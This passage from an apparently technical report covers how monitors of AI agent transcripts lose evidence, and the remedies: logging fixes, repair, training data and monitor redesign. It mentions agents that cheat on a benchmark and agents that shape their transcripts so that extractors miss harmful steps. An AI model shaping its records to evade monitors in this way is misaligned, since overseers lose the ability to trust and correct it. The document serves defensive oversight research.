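*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI research agents still can't locate cheating well enough on its benchmark, HackBench. An agent might also write its transcript so that an extractor overlooks the harmful part. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, and recommend keeping the original transcripts for serious decisions.

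Reading the full transcript when the summary is likely to be incomplete is a partial safeguard. In the computer-use runs, a reader that did this whenever the ledger writer reached its output limit had an AUROC of 0.844. It processed about a quarter as many tokens as a reader that always used the full transcript, excluding those processed by the ledger writer, which still had to read every transcript once. This safeguard catches only visible failures, because a short, fluent ledger can still omit a crucial line.

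Later stages can lose evidence too. GovAI notes that a filter may discard a transcript that the monitor correctly flagged, and recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers. A developer who adds an extractor should test the whole process, from the original transcript to the final decision.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

More training data, repaired inputs and a redesigned oversight model suit different faults.

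| Fault | What to try first | Where training data still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lost by accident | Fix the logging and mark any gaps | Learning how often runs with marked gaps turn out to be bad |
| Altered text with its meaning intact | Restore the text or convert the format | Alterations that software can't reverse, especially for small probes |
| Long irrelevant passages | Change how a probe combines scores, or extract evidence for a monitor | Misbehaviour spread over many steps |
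| A record shaped by the agent | Log actions separately, beyond the agent's control | Recent evasions, with labels from another source |
| Unfamiliar misbehaviour in a complete record | Give clearer instructions or use a more capable monitor | Examples of more kinds of misbehaviour |

Repairing the logs has an advantage when several oversight models read them, because one correction helps every model and remains useful when the developer replaces the agent. If the developer can't change the logs, for example because another company runs the agent, realistic training data is the better option. For some faults, redesigning the oversight model can avoid the expense of both. For instance, changing how a probe combines scores avoided most of the 22-fold increase in training cost that came with long transcripts.

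To estimate how much repair leaves for training to fix, a developer can have the monitor score three copies of the same labelled runs: intact, degraded and repaired. Suppose it catches 90% of bad runs in the intact copies, 60% in the degraded ones and 80% in the repaired ones, all at a 1% false alarm rate. Repair has then recovered 20 of the 30 percentage points lost. Training on repaired inputs could recover some of the other 10, but only where those inputs still contain the evidence.
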